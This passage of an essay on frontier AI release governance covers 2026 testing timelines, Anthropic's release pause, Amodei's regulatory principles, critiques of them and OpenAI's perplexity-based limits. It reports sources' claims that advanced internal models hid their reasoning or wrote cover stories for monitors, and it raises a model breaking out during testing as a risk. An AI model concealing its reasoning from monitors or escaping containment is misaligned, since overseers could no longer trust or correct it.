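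Companies can meet such duties with documents written for the purpose. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a *Frontier Governance Framework* that explains how its practices match the European and Californian rules, but it still bases its decisions on the *Preparedness Framework*. It applies the governance framework to models it has deployed externally and, in some cases, to internal models where the risk is that a model evades oversight. Mowshowitz objects more sharply to Anthropic's separate document for California, which he takes as a sign that a company will write one submission for the law and another "for real". Separate documents can reflect different legal definitions, but the public should know which one the company uses to decide on a launch.

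The US government has also relied on requests. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* reports that an executive order of June 2026 asked companies to give the government new models 30 days before general release, and divided the testing among several national security bodies. Six companies signed the White House accord of September 2026, which covers internal controls, outside auditors and oversight by company boards, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. The government did stop the release of Claude Fable 5 by using export controls, but that order came three days after the launch and was not based on any published safety standard.

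### How much time testers get

Some earlier launches allowed less than thirty days for safety testing. In July 2024, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had compressed its main safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a launch date, and that some staff felt pressured. OpenAI acknowledged that the launch was stressful for its teams but denied cutting corners.

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days to assess its newest models, instead of the months it once allowed. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that testers found some dangerous abilities only two months into the work. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly through automation, and that it tested thoroughly for catastrophic risks.

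Both accounts can be true. A company with enough computers can run a million questions overnight, so a shorter schedule doesn't have to mean fewer automatic tests. Other work doesn't speed up in the same way. The trial with novices in a biology laboratory lasted eight weeks, and people who attack a model's safeguards need time to learn how it behaves. A one-week launch schedule therefore limits both the kinds and the amount of evidence a company can collect. Both reports rely heavily on unnamed sources, and neither shows that a longer test would have changed the decision to release.

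In *I take responsibility*, Constantin (2026) reports that Amodei said Anthropic held Mythos back for four months for safety reasons. The leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a developer that takes an extra month to test may lose most of its lead, while its caution largely benefits people who aren't its customers. Companies have less reason to fear losing their lead if they all face the same minimum testing period.

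### Doubts and pauses in November 2026

By late 2026, some of the people closest to the strongest models doubted that any of these methods could make those models ready for release. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published by Axios on 24 November, Mills (2026) reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be released safely. She spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

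Mills' sources also worry about the evidence itself. Researchers have relied on reading a model's reasoning to catch bad intentions, but the sources said the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a cover story for the monitors. If that is right, a safety case that depends on such monitoring loses one of its main supports just as the model becomes more dangerous. The report doesn't show how common these doubts are among thousands of staff, and worried people have more reason to talk to a journalist.

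The companies were also debating whether to keep their best models for internal use only. This would keep the models away from criminals, but it would not contain a model that breaks out during a test, and it would leave a few companies with abilities that nobody else could examine. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down even if that hurt the company. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

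Six days later, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models. According to the essay, the company must improve its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect harmful requests, before it resumes releases, a condition that Johnson (2026) quotes in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. Anthropic had found that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". Amodei also wrote that Anthropic had limited the internal use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its controls.

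The release pause has no stated end date. The six weeks in many headlines refer to a separate decision to move the start of training for Anthropic's next model from November to January. Some reports, including Johnson's, confused the two. Lotz (2026) explains in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the training delay was meant to give the company time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

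A release gate should stop a release when a filter is too weak, and Anthropic deserves credit for applying one to its own products. But the condition as quoted sets no minimum success rate for the classifiers and names no one outside Anthropic who will check. The company could have published targets, such as the share of known jailbreaks the classifiers must block and the share of harmless requests they may wrongly block.

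Amodei wants the law to supply some of what is missing. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* quotes his call for "rigorous, mandatory testing" by government agencies or organisations they license. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) gives the fullest account of his five principles:

- Developers would have to assess risks when they start training a frontier model and when they start using it internally, as well as before general release.
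- Government agencies or licensed testers would test and audit models, and the authorities could block training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable.
- Independent evaluators would have nearly the same access as employees.
- Developers would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve the next generation, and a regulator could extend the wait.
- Models above certain levels of capability would have to meet matching safety standards, or the authorities could stop their training or deployment.

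The second and fifth principles would mean that a developer is no longer the only judge of its own release gates. Anthropic is trying a much shorter waiting period of 14 days, with an exemption for safety research.

Mowshowitz supports most of the proposals but doubts that they are strong enough. He points out that the leading laboratories already test their models and use outside testers, so a law requiring tests would change little unless it also settled who decides whether a result is good enough. He also thinks that evaluators inside the companies have not received the full access they were promised. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, makes the opposite criticism in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). He argues that Amodei would let officials turn AI off without explaining what would keep them in check, and that large companies can afford such rules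 while newcomers can't. The proposals would spare most newcomers because they apply only to developers at or near the frontier, but his question about the regulator deserves an answer, starting with clear grounds for blocking a model and a right of appeal.

Others doubted the pause itself. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that no outsider saw the original date for the training run or will see the day it starts, and that Anthropic alone decides when it is satisfied. The article accepts that the delay probably happened, because Anthropic had disclosed a training delay of more than a month to investors in October, before its shares went on sale, and a false statement in that disclosure would carry legal risk. It also notes that Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, so the products it could sell that quarter had arrived on time. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic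 hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the shares rose about 7% after the announcement, but this doesn't show that the pause was insincere, since Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy the shares that day. The objection that outsiders can't verify the pause is much stronger, and embedded evaluators could answer it if they were free to publish the dates and the reasons.

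OpenAI responded within hours with a proposal for shared limits. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time their models were about to cross an agreed level of capability. Common standards would mean that a company didn't fall behind because it took more precautions. OpenAI wants to base the levels partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the correct token at position *i* the probability $p_i$, its perplexity over *N* tokens is

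$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

A model that gives every correct token a 25% chance has a perplexity of 4, and lower is better. Perplexity improves smoothly as models do, so it could give earlier warning of an approaching limit than a test that models suddenly pass. But it is a poor basis for comparing companies, as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges. One reason is that models divide text differently. Suppose one model splits a passage into 100 tokens and gives each a 1 in 16 chance, while another splits it into 200 and gives each a 1 in 4 chance. Both give the whole passage the same probability, but their perplexities are 16 and 4. Perplexity also misses gains from step-by-step reasoning, and outsiders can't verify OpenAI's published figures. The proposal doesn't specify who would enforce the limits.

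Google, meanwhile, kept releasing models. Freedom Bunker, a partisan site, counts four frontier models in the Gemini 4 family between mid-October and 18 November. On 18 November, Google launched Gemini 4 Neon and claimed that it ranked first on an index of coding agents. Google's safeguards may have been ready when Anthropic's weren't, so the continued releases don't show that Google tested its models less carefully. Outsiders can't compare the two companies, because they don't have to meet a common standard or publish how close they came to failing their own.
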